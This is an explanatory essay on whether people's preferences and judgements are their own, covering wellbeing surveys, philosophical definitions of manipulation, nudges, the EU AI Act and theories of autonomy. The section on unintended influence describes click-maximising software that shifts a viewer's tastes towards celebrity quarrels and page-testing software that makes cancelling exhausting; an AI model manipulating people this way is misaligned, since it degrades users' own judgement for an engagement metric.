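# Measuring whether people's preferences and judgements are free from manipulation

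## Why a high wellbeing score does not settle the matter

Governments and researchers measure subjective wellbeing by asking people how their lives are going. By 2023, close to 90% of countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). People can report being satisfied because their lives are good, or because someone has shaped what they want and believe. The second case puts in doubt their personal autonomy, which means governing oneself by motives and judgements that are one's own. Philosophers have long written about autonomy, and work on telling the two cases apart also comes from political theory, economics, survey research and, more recently, studies of AI systems.

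### Two countries with one score

In two hypothetical countries, people rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average. In one, the open country, people have compared several ways of living, argued about them, and mostly got what they decided they wanted. In the other, the trained country, schools teach from the first year that it is greedy to want more than a room, a ration and a steady job. The state broadcaster credits the ruler with every harvest, and no foreign news gets in. Adults there get the little they want and are grateful to the ruler for it.

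People who have been manipulated into feeling satisfied believe what they tell the interviewer. A convincing promise of anonymity would correct many of the false answers people give out of fear, but it would not change an answer that the person believes.

The best-known country ranking, the World Happiness Report, rests on a question that makes the mechanism easy to see. As Smithsonian Magazine's *Finland Is Named the Happiest Country in the World* explains, about 1,000 people per country each year picture a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and name the step they stand on. Each respondent therefore supplies the top of the scale. Suppose an outsider could grade lives from 0 to 100, and that people answered by a simple rule:

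score = 10 × (life now ÷ best life the person can picture)

On the outsider's scale, life in the open country is at 70 and the best life people there can picture is at 100, which gives a score of 7. In the trained country, the figures are 35 and 50, so the score is also 7. People don't do this calculation in an interview, and nobody has the outsider's scale. But the arithmetic shows that a wide range of lives can produce a score of 7, provided that the best life people can picture changes too.

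Real countries can also have the same wellbeing score. Czechia and the United Arab Emirates both score 6.821 in the 2026 happiness ranking, which averages three years of answers and appears in full in the Happier Lives Institute's *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026?* (2026). But *Countries and Territories*, by the American organisation Freedom House, gives Czechia 95 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and the Emirates 18. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 0 out of 4 for free and independent media, and 1 out of 4 for academic freedom and schooling without extensive political indoctrination.

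The tie shows only that two countries can differ by 77 points in political and civil freedom with no difference in how their people rate their lives. It does not make the Emirates the trained country. The great majority of its residents are noncitizens, many of whom grew up under other governments. The country is also rich, so its residents may rate their lives highly for ordinary reasons. Czech answers may also be influenced by advertisers or parties, despite the free press.

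Asking people directly whether they are free may not solve the problem, because their answers are also judgements and may have been shaped by whatever shaped their ratings of life. The survey behind the ranking includes such a question, though the answers do not count towards a country's score. *UAE ranks 21st globally, first in Arab world in 2026 Happiness Report* (2026), from the Indian outlet Madhyamam, notes that the Emirates came fourth in the world on this question. Perhaps residents do have wide choice in the matters they care about, such as work and money, or perhaps they have learned not to count the choices they lack.

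### Preferences, judgements, values and who governs them

A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another, and it shows in what people choose or tell an interviewer. A judgement is a considered verdict about what is true, good or right, such as "my life is going well". A value is a lasting standard by which a person forms preferences and judgements across many situations. When a woman in the trained country picks the small flat over the large one, she shows a preference. Her rating of her life as 7 out of 10 is a judgement. Her conviction that wanting more is greedy is a value, and both the choice and the rating follow from it. Training people's values takes less effort than training their preferences and judgements one by one, because those on matters that no lesson mentions will tend to follow from the values.

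Autonomy has two parts, competence and authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes them, and Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) explain both in *Autonomy by Design*. Competence covers the psychological abilities used in practical reasoning, including memory, imagination, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that the motives and values that drive a person are their own, and not distorted or illegitimately influenced from outside. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own.

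Either part can fail without the other. The woman with the small flat may budget well, keep her promises and reason carefully from her beliefs, so the doubt about her concerns authenticity. A smoker who wants to quit but cannot has the opposite problem, because she knows what she values but lacks the control to act on it. She may still run the rest of her life well, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a person can be autonomous overall but not in one particular activity.

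Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that supposedly subverts the target's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has run out of reasons to give Tonya for doing what he wants. He might make her feel guilty, heighten a fear until it outweighs everything else, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Theorists disagree about what, if anything, these tactics have in common. They also use the word "manipulation" for indoctrination or brainwashing that reprograms most of a person's mental states. The schools of the trained country fall somewhere between Irving's tactics and that extreme.

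### Raising the score by changing the person

Researchers and economists usually measure wellbeing by life satisfaction, by feelings, or by how far people get what they prefer. Anyone with enough influence over a population can raise all of these without changing its circumstances.

People's life satisfaction scores can change just because their opinion of what matters has changed. Surveys commonly ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives overall from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). In *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, Plant (2023) imagines a person who decides one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which he has done, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England. His rating falls from the top of the scale to the bottom overnight, though nothing else in his life has changed. Plant points out that if the ratings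 were all that mattered, a government might find it easier to encourage a rosier view of life than to improve people's income, health and work.

Feelings are harder to change, because wanting to be cheerful does not make anyone cheerful for long, as Plant also notes. A government that tracked daily moods would therefore gain less from a campaign of positive thinking, but it could use drugs instead. In *Happiness and Public Choice*, Frey and Stutzer (2010) consider a state that raises its national happiness indicator by inducing citizens to take a "happiness pill". The pill would raise the indicator just as well as a real improvement in people's daily lives.

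The third measure, satisfied preferences, can rise without any improvement in people's circumstances if preferences that are hard to satisfy are removed or ones that are easy to satisfy are added. Frey and Stutzer also describe a policy that does the former, in which the state lowers people's material aspirations so that they appreciate later benefits more. Plant illustrates the latter with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone injects you with a drug that makes you intensely want another dose every morning, and then supplies the doses for life. Neither the desire nor the injection feels good or bad. You gain thousands of strong desires, all of them satisfied, but your life is no better.

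Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict, thinking about her whole life, does not want to be an addict, so getting her morning doses no longer counts towards her wellbeing. But the woman in the trained country wants her whole life to be as it is, because her teachers shaped that desire. Plant argues that rating one's life amounts to comparing it with one's overall desires for it. If so, Parfit's revised measure is equivalent to life satisfaction and has the same problem described earlier.

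Changing the person is sometimes benign. Successful treatment for depression raises all of these measures without changing the patient's job or housing, and hardly anyone objects. Therapy and the trained country's schools can produce the same rise, so the size of the rise cannot distinguish them.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that wellbeing scores track a real state of mind, but it does not show where the standards behind people's answers came from. Frey and Stutzer list some of this evidence: people who report high wellbeing smile more in company, sleep better and are less likely to kill themselves, and their friends and spouses rate them as happy too. In the trained country, people who had been through the training and answered sincerely would presumably also smile and sleep well. Frey and Stutzer write that treating reported wellbeing as a stand-in for a person's welfare requires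 assuming that people judge their lives by the standards they would themselves like to pursue, an assumption that is in doubt in the trained country.

This problem matters more once governments try to raise the wellbeing score. Frey and Stutzer recall that governments removed the long-term unemployed from the workforce statistics when the unemployment rate became politically important, and that several European states used accounting tricks to meet the deficit limit for joining the monetary union. An auditor can catch tricks like these because the published figure doesn't match the facts, but a government that raises reported wellbeing by lowering its citizens' aspirations publishes an accurate figure, so an audit would not catch it. Stutzer (2019) worries in *Happiness and Public Policy* that citizens under a policy of maximising reported wellbeing become "targets of mental state management"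 and lose their say in politics.

Both works conclude that no calculation of total happiness can settle whether the pill or the lowered aspirations are acceptable, and that citizens should decide such things at the constitutional level, where nobody knows how the rules will affect them personally. This is sensible in the open country, but in the trained country a constitutional assembly would probably ratify the schools. The proposal depends on voters' judgements already being their own, so it cannot test whether they are.

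### The person, the history and the surroundings

Besides the wellbeing score, an investigator could examine the person's state, the process that formed their values, or their surroundings. Theories of autonomy differ partly over which of these matters, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The state of the person depends on how her motives and values fit together now. She may identify with what she values, or experience it as something foreign that she would be glad to lose. In the best-known account, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person is autonomous when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Researchers can easily ask about this in a survey, but the woman in the trained country would pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard objection that oppression can taint people's reflections about their desires as much as the desires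 themselves.

The process is how she came to hold her values: what she read, who taught her, what she could compare, and what happened to those who asked questions. Asking her about it is a weak method because people often do not notice what changed them. Buijsman and colleagues raise this worry about professionals who rely on AI advice, whose values within their field may shift without their noticing. Evidence about the process has to come from records, from following people over time, or from a baseline of similar people who did not undergo the influence.

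A person's surroundings are the people and institutions now trying to influence her, and their power to do so. Researchers can study these without interviewing her, by finding out who owns the newspapers, what the curriculum contains and whether critics go to prison. The Freedom House ratings are a measure of this kind. They show exposure to influence but not its effect, as an air-quality reading shows what people breathe but not who has fallen ill. Some philosophers nonetheless include surroundings in the definition of autonomy, and hold that a person whose choices others command is not autonomous even if she entered that condition freely.

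Findings about one of these do not carry over to the others. A dissident in the trained country who has read smuggled books and thought hard about them has a sound history in terrible surroundings. In the open country, a controlling husband may have destroyed a woman's confidence even though the press stayed free. Plant describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who cannot stop believing that his actions are wrong, though he would like to. He does not identify with this belief, and moving to a more tolerant city would improve his surroundings at once but might not change the belief.

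### Influence that nobody escapes

Other people influence every judgement a person makes, so the absence of influence cannot be what makes a judgement her own. Parents choose a child's first language, schools and friends supply most of what she compares things with, and even the words in which she later examines her upbringing came from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as a serious objection to any ideal of autonomy that requires people to step back from all their social ties at once. Under such an ideal, the open country and the trained country both score zero, so the measure cannot be used to compare them. The entry also says that any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, so long as they are free of debilitating illness and oppressive conditions.

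It is little better to treat every influence except rational argument as illegitimate. By that standard, a friend's enthusiasm would be illegitimate if it got someone to try the cello, and so would most of what makes people care about anything.

The opposite mistake is to infer that deliberate influence is harmless because some influence is inevitable. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them, sometimes argue this way. On this argument, a surgeon who has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first may as well choose the order that leads the patient to the better decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just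 as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. This bump is not excused by the fact that some bumping was unavoidable. The surgeon may still have a good defence, but the inevitability of some influence is not enough.

A usable criterion must therefore distinguish legitimate influences from illegitimate ones, as the word "illegitimately" in the definition of authenticity requires. This will be hard to do by looking at motives, because a teacher in the trained country may love her pupils and believe what she teaches about the ruler as sincerely as a teacher in the open country believes in fair play. Neither class consented to its lessons, and both will grow up endorsing them. Any difference between the two classrooms must lie elsewhere, perhaps in whether pupils would still accept the lesson after learning how other people live, or in what happens to a child who asks questions.

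## What counts as manipulation

The teacher in the trained country believes everything she tells her pupils about the ruler. Under one influential definition of manipulation, she is not manipulating them because she is sincere, but under another she is, sincere or not, if she does not care whether her lessons show them any reason to believe what she teaches. The number of manipulated judgements in a population therefore depends on which definition an investigator picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in March 2026, raises serious problems for every candidate definition.

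Philosophers test these definitions on examples, and four difficult ones show most of the differences between the definitions. One, devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill and retold by Klenk (2021) in *(Online) manipulation*, is a guilt trip that the target can clearly see. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, but her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend, he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to feel guilty. Janice cancels the trip.

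The other three examples are subtler. A surgeon who favours an operation says that 90% of patients survive it, rather than that 10% die, because patients seem to choose surgery more often when they hear the first figure. A cafeteria manager puts healthy food at eye level so that customers will take it. An official who wants a new road tells a minister only true things, but leaves out the studies that count against the road.

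### Bypassed reason and hidden influence

Many writers say that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that work without any deliberation, such as hypnosis, or subliminal advertising if it were as powerful as people imagine. Janice deliberates about her parents' fear and decides to stay at home, so on this reading Mike does not manipulate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of the everyday tactics Irving might use on Tonya would count as manipulation either.

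A looser reading counts any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This covers Mike, but if every non-rational influence perverts a decision, it also covers a health campaign that shows graphic pictures of what smoking does, and a candidate who dresses up for a job interview. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives testimony as another false positive, since people often accept what a credible witness tells them without consciously reasoning about it. Counting fitting emotions and well-placed trust as rational could exclude these cases, but someone would then have to say which emotions are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

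Massimo Renzo gives a more careful version, in which the manipulator exploits the target's reason. He defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the one-sided briefing much better than the idea of bypassing reason does, because the minister may reason impeccably from the file he is given, and the official is counting on him to do so. It remains open whether the reasons that matter are the minister's own as he sees them, the ones that serve his interests, or the moral ones. On any of these versions, an observer would need a record of the target's reasoning, including what he weighed and what he would have weighed if he had known of it.

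Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum base their definition on awareness instead of rationality. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. A failed attempt to hide the influence does not count. An earlier version by the political theorist Alan Ware, described in *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021), explicitly includes withholding information from someone who does not know or understand how this affects their choice. The official therefore manipulates the minister, as long as the minister does not suspect the gaps, and the surgeon probably manipulates the patient too.

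If manipulation must be hidden, Mike does not manipulate anyone, because he hides nothing. Klenk considers this a decisive objection and gives a digital example. A woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reports that Susser and his colleagues would classify open influence of this kind as either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. Their reply is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily complain about when they say that someone manipulated them.

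Klenk also points out that, oddly, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated him under this definition if the buyer sees through the appeal, even though the salesman does the same to everyone else. Klenk worries that this would encourage governments to train the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. This worry is a weaker objection than the examples, since a definition can be correct even if people base a lazy policy on it. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because an observer has to record what the target was aware of, and asking "did you notice that the shop put the fruit at eye level?" draws the target's attention to the influence.

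### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's 1996 account has probably shaped the recent debate more than any other. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should agree with what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most. He defines manipulation as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". Werner states the test precisely: A manipulates R if and only if A intentionally influences R's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what A considers ideal for R.

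Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own standards. He chose this test because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and because it makes manipulation resemble lying, which is saying what you yourself believe to be false. The test has surprising results for the four cases. Mike is not manipulating Janice, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty. The surgeon manipulates the patient only if she thinks the 90% figure leaves him calmer than he should be. The cafeteria manager is not manipulating anyone, because he thinks that wanting salad is an improvement. The official is manipulating if he considers the missing studies relevant, but not if he honestly thinks they are rubbish.

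This is also the definition under which the sincere teacher is not manipulating anyone. Werner illustrates the problem with two invented characters. A racist school principal talks down to a pupil from an oppressed group to frighten her, because he sincerely believes that fear of his own group is the right state for her to be in. Egon, an extreme egoist, believes that everyone's ideal state is whatever serves Egon. On this account, neither can easily manipulate anyone, however much deception and emotional pressure he uses. Most people would call both of them manipulators, and it is hard to see why holding a more outrageous view of other people should make someone less of one.

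Other philosophers therefore prefer an objective standard, under which manipulation leads people into attitudes that are actually faulty. In the trained country, an outsider could apply this standard to some lessons but not others. Rainfall records would show whether the ruler deserves credit for the harvest, but no record would show whether it is greedy to want more than one room. Noggle's standard requires evidence of what the influencer wanted and believed, which an investigator might find in memos, drafts or testimony from colleagues.

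Defining manipulation as trickery also fits badly with nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which may involve no false belief. Other accounts treat these tactics as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

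Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that coercion begins where incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. If manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, Mike manipulates Janice, but the surgeon, the manager and the official do not manipulate anyone. Most proponents of this account say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. To apply the account, an observer would record the message and what the target would lose by refusing.

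Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases than either alone, but it does not explain why the two belong together. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty attitude, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Suppose Janice gives in to pressure to cancel a holiday. She makes this second kind of mistake if she still thinks, all things considered, that she should go. But if she has decided that the holiday is not worth a week of her parents' misery, she has not obviously made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this part of the theory will convince people.

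### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method. On his definition, M aims to manipulate S if and only if two conditions hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method; and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Someone can manipulate without wanting to mislead. The manipulator wants a result, and would have used the same method even if it had shown the target no reasons. Klenk compares this indifference to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker does not care whether what he says is true.

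Mike counts as a manipulator on this view, and so does the surgeon if she picked her wording simply because it works. Klenk accepts that many parents also count, as do well-meaning designers who arrange people's options for their own good. Such designers may care very much that people have good reasons to eat salad, but they don't show people those reasons by putting it at eye level. Klenk can accept this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that parents are often justified. The drawback is that an investigator who finds manipulation in this sense learns much less about whether anything has gone wrong.

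To apply the definition, an observer has to find out why the influencer chose one method over another. Klenk suggests comparing what the influencer did with what they would have done if they had aimed to reveal reasons. An official with that aim would have included the unfavourable studies, so leaving them out is evidence of indifference. Klenk admits that the idea of revealing reasons needs a fuller account. Until it has one, two investigators could construct different ideal briefings and reach different verdicts.

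### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a single definition of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features all bear on whether an influence is manipulative, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen developed a fuller view of this kind in 2025. He argued that to call an influence manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. This comparison fits better the more features are present, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departure from what people expect in the situation, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other kinds of influence.

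Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow a comparison between manipulation and mountains, which geologists study without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly where hills stop and mountains start. They also point out that if manipulative acts share no common element, there may be no single moral reason that counts against all of them.

The table applies each approach to the four cases. Many verdicts depend on facts that the short descriptions leave open.

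| Approach | Open guilt trip | "90% survival" | Food at eye level | One-sided briefing | What an observer must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rational influence on deliberation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | The target's reasoning |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the patient is unaware of it | Yes, unless customers notice | Yes, if the minister suspects nothing | The target's awareness |
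| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | No, because Mike thinks the guilt fitting | Only if the surgeon thinks it misleads | No | Yes, if the official thinks the missing studies relevant | The influencer's aim and beliefs |
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes | No | No | No | The message and the cost of refusing |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Yes | Yes, if chosen only for effect | Why the influencer chose the method |
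| Cluster of features | Strong resemblance | Some resemblance | Weak resemblance | Some resemblance | Each feature, and its degree |

No case gets the same answer in every row, and the message alone is rarely enough to tell whether it is manipulative. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. This limits what researchers can learn by counting manipulative phrases in text, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

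Barnhill suggests that people who disagree about what manipulation is can still identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. This is sound advice for measurement, because a single count of "manipulated people" is useful only to readers who share the investigator's definition. A study that separately records concealment, pressure and the influencer's reasons for choosing a method remains useful to readers who define manipulation differently.

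We can set aside cases where someone manipulates a person's situation rather than their mind, a distinction Noggle draws. For example, a party that redraws electoral districts to its advantage can win without changing what any voter thinks. That may be a serious wrong, but the voters' judgements are as much their own as before.

### Nudges and unavoidable framing

The surgeon and the cafeteria manager both use nudges. Neither nudge is justified merely because some influence is unavoidable, as it is when the manager has to put something at eye level. Some bumping is unavoidable on a crowded subway car too, but that does not excuse the passenger who deliberately bumped his rival off it.

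The answer removes one excuse but doesn't show that the surgeon has done anything wrong, and her reasons may be far better than the passenger's. The survival figure may correct the patient's exaggerated fear of surgery, or the surgeon may be happy to give the mortality figure as well and explain why she began with survival. A surgeon who relies on the patient not working out the mortality figure has no such defence.

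Nudges that only provide information seem less likely to be manipulative, but someone still has to choose which information to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. Philosophers have tried to sort acceptable nudges from manipulative ones by the psychological process each relies on, but have not reached a consensus. Several argue that some nudges are justified even if they are manipulative.

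That position is coherent because an influence can be manipulative without being wrong overall, and can even support a person's autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner, but is tempted to go back. If Irving plays on her emotions to stop her, he helps her keep to her own decision. It would still have been better to help her without manipulation, which suggests that there is a moral reason against his method even here. Sarah Buss goes further and denies that manipulation generally undermines autonomy, since the target still makes the choice. Her argument depends on how much autonomy requires. If it includes the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively, a person acting on false information has lost some autonomy, even though she still chooses.

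### Influence that nobody intended

Suppose a viewer clicks on 5 of every 100 gardening videos a website shows her, but would click on 8 of every 100 videos of celebrity quarrels if she acquired a taste for them. Software that tries out sequences of videos and keeps those that raise total clicks may show her quarrels until she acquires that taste. This can happen even though nobody at the company planned it and the software wasn't programmed to favour either subject.

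Most accounts of manipulation assume that the manipulator has intentions. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two versions of this requirement. The general version requires only that the manipulator be capable of forming intentions, while the specific version requires an intention with a particular content, such as the intention to lead someone astray in Noggle's account. Kate Manne's example of Joan casts doubt on the specific version. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. It is plausible both that she is manipulating them and that she has no conscious intention of doing so. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get their way and be reckless about the means.

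Joan is a person with motives, but the website's software may have none. On Noggle's 1996 account, the software cannot manipulate the viewer because it has no ideals for her to fall short of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that this is manipulation, say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame the designers for taking too little care.

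Klenk prefers to define manipulation by function rather than intention. The function of the "watch next" suggestion is to keep people watching, and showing them reasons to watch plays no part in why the system selects it. The software therefore functions manipulatively, whatever anyone intended. Similarly, a website owner might use software that tests several page designs and automatically installs the one that sells most. If that design makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription, the owner's indifference to how the page works is enough for manipulation. Evidence may be easier to get here than with people, because companies can disclose what they told a system to maximise and which designs it rejected. But Klenk also worries that his criterion might count all generative AI systems as manipulative, and so fail to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

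Klenk (2022) argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that whether someone has been manipulated is a separate question from whether anyone acted manipulatively. On his account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's belief that his wife is unfaithful would be manipulated even if it were true, because it comes from Iago's scheming, but the same belief would not be manipulated if it came from a bad dream. Technology can cause unintended injustices, so it can leave people manipulated.

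Separating the two questions helps anyone studying whether judgements are people's own, because they have to explain the viewer's change of taste whether or not the software has any moral status. The appeal to injustice is less useful in practice, because researchers can record clicks but would need a theory of what the company owed the viewer before they could say it wronged her.

### What the law prohibits

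The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain manipulative AI systems without settling philosophers' disagreement about what manipulation is. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The prohibition has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published guidelines that distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

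The Act thus combines hidden influence and trickery with a baseline, the decision the person would otherwise have made. Because an effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself simply by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, although the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about systems that learned their techniques without being told to. The Act probably would not cover the video website, because a new taste for celebrity quarrels is hardly significant harm. The same threshold excludes much of what matters for wellbeing surveys, because a person may suffer no harm that she or a court would recognise when someone else lowers her standards.

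In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped introduce the idea of nudges, offers two grounds for a moral right not to be manipulated. The Kantian ground is that manipulation, like lying, deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfare ground is that people usually know their own lives best, and manipulators replace their choices with those of outsiders who lack that knowledge.

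A legal right against manipulation is harder to draft. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) warns that it could be too vague or cover too much, and recommends starting with bans on the most egregious practices. An approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. He mainly compares manipulation to theft, which the law should forbid whether the thief uses force, lies or manipulation. The comparison works well for a subscription that a customer never meant to buy, since she can say what she lost and ask for it back. It is harder to apply to the pupils in the trained country, who would not report losing anything.

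## What makes a preference a person's own

The pupils in the trained country approve of their values and cannot remember having others. According to one influential theory, this kind of approval is what makes a desire a person's own.

### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin built this theory on the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is for something in the world, such as a drug or a promotion. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt gave most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act.

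Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but does not want to act on the craving. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that this man can meaningfully describe what moves him as "a force other than his own". *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, explains that the willing addict wants his craving to move him, and if it faded he would do whatever he could to get it back. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. All three take the drug, but only the willing addict makes the craving his own. On a strict version of the theory, it is his own even if he could not resist it.

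Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, but he added that the process of identifying must meet certain procedural constraints. Philosophers call such theories hierarchical because they arrange desires in levels. Frankfurt's theory is also structural, because it makes autonomy depend only on how a person's current attitudes fit together. It doesn't favour any way of life, so a nun and a gambler can both be autonomous.

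One difficulty is that the meaning of "identify" is unclear. If it means admitting that a desire is part of oneself, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving too. If it means approving of the desire, the theory excludes too much, since a man's competitiveness is his own even if he wishes he were less competitive.

Another problem is that the second-order desire seems to need a warrant of its own. If a craving belongs to a man only because he approves of it through a higher desire, one can ask what makes the higher desire his. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question again, and so on without end. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by saying that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later called his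 own notion of decisive commitment "terribly obscure".

Frankfurt then appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This stops the regress, because an absence is not another desire that needs approval. But a person may feel no restlessness either because she has thought her life through or because her teachers made sure she would never feel any.

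### Approval that someone else installed

Suppose a hypnotist makes a man want to hand over his savings and wholeheartedly approve of that desire. On a structural theory, the desire is now the man's own, even if the hypnotist also adjusted the man's other attitudes to match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a manipulator could even make each of a person's endorsements highly responsive to reasons.

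John Christman considered whether coherence over a whole life would solve the problem, and concluded that it would not. In Christman (1991), *Autonomy and Personal History*, he points out that brainwashers might condition someone so severely that she goes on developing her life according to their directives. He therefore looked at how people come to have their desires, and proposed conditions that Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

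- she did not resist the development of the desire when attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
- her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her self-reflection is minimally rational; and
- her self-reflection involves no self-deception.

The no-resistance condition applies even to people who didn't notice a preference forming. A man might love jazz because his sister played it every evening when he was ten. He never noticed the taste forming, but he presumably wouldn't have minded if he had. Another man might dislike his neighbours because a politician paid people to spread rumours about them. If he would have resisted the dislike had he noticed it forming, it fails the condition, even if he is comfortable with it now.

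Without the condition on inhibiting factors, the hypnotist's victim would pass, since hypnotised people don't resist much. Christman deliberately keeps the rationality condition weak. He requires that a person's beliefs contain no manifest inconsistencies and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she also prefers tea to cocoa. He does not require her to have objectively good reasons, because autonomy would then no longer depend on real people's judgements. Self-deception would disqualify, for example, a man who tells himself that he joined a church out of faith when he joined it to find customers.

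Paul Benson objected that people whose training went deep enough can still meet these conditions. His example is an eighteen-year-old college student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance so thoroughly that she probably would not have resisted it even if she had watched it develop. The trained country raises the same problem. A nine-year-old there who pays close attention to a lesson on greed has already had three years of such lessons, and judges this one by what they taught her.

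Christman could answer that the earlier lessons inhibited her self-reflection. He would then have to explain why the trained country's schools inhibit reflection but an ordinary upbringing does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty for historical theories, because it is very hard to separate reasoning that supports autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the idea of autonomy.

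### From resistance to alienation

In 1993, Alfred Mele raised objections about what happens after a desire has formed. *Beyond History* summarises his position as saying that full autonomy requires autonomy in developing an attitude, in continuing to have it, and in how it influences one's behaviour. A man might take up gambling freely and rationally, and ten years later be unable to lose his taste for it or control how much he gambles. He would still meet Christman's conditions, because nothing was wrong with how the taste developed.

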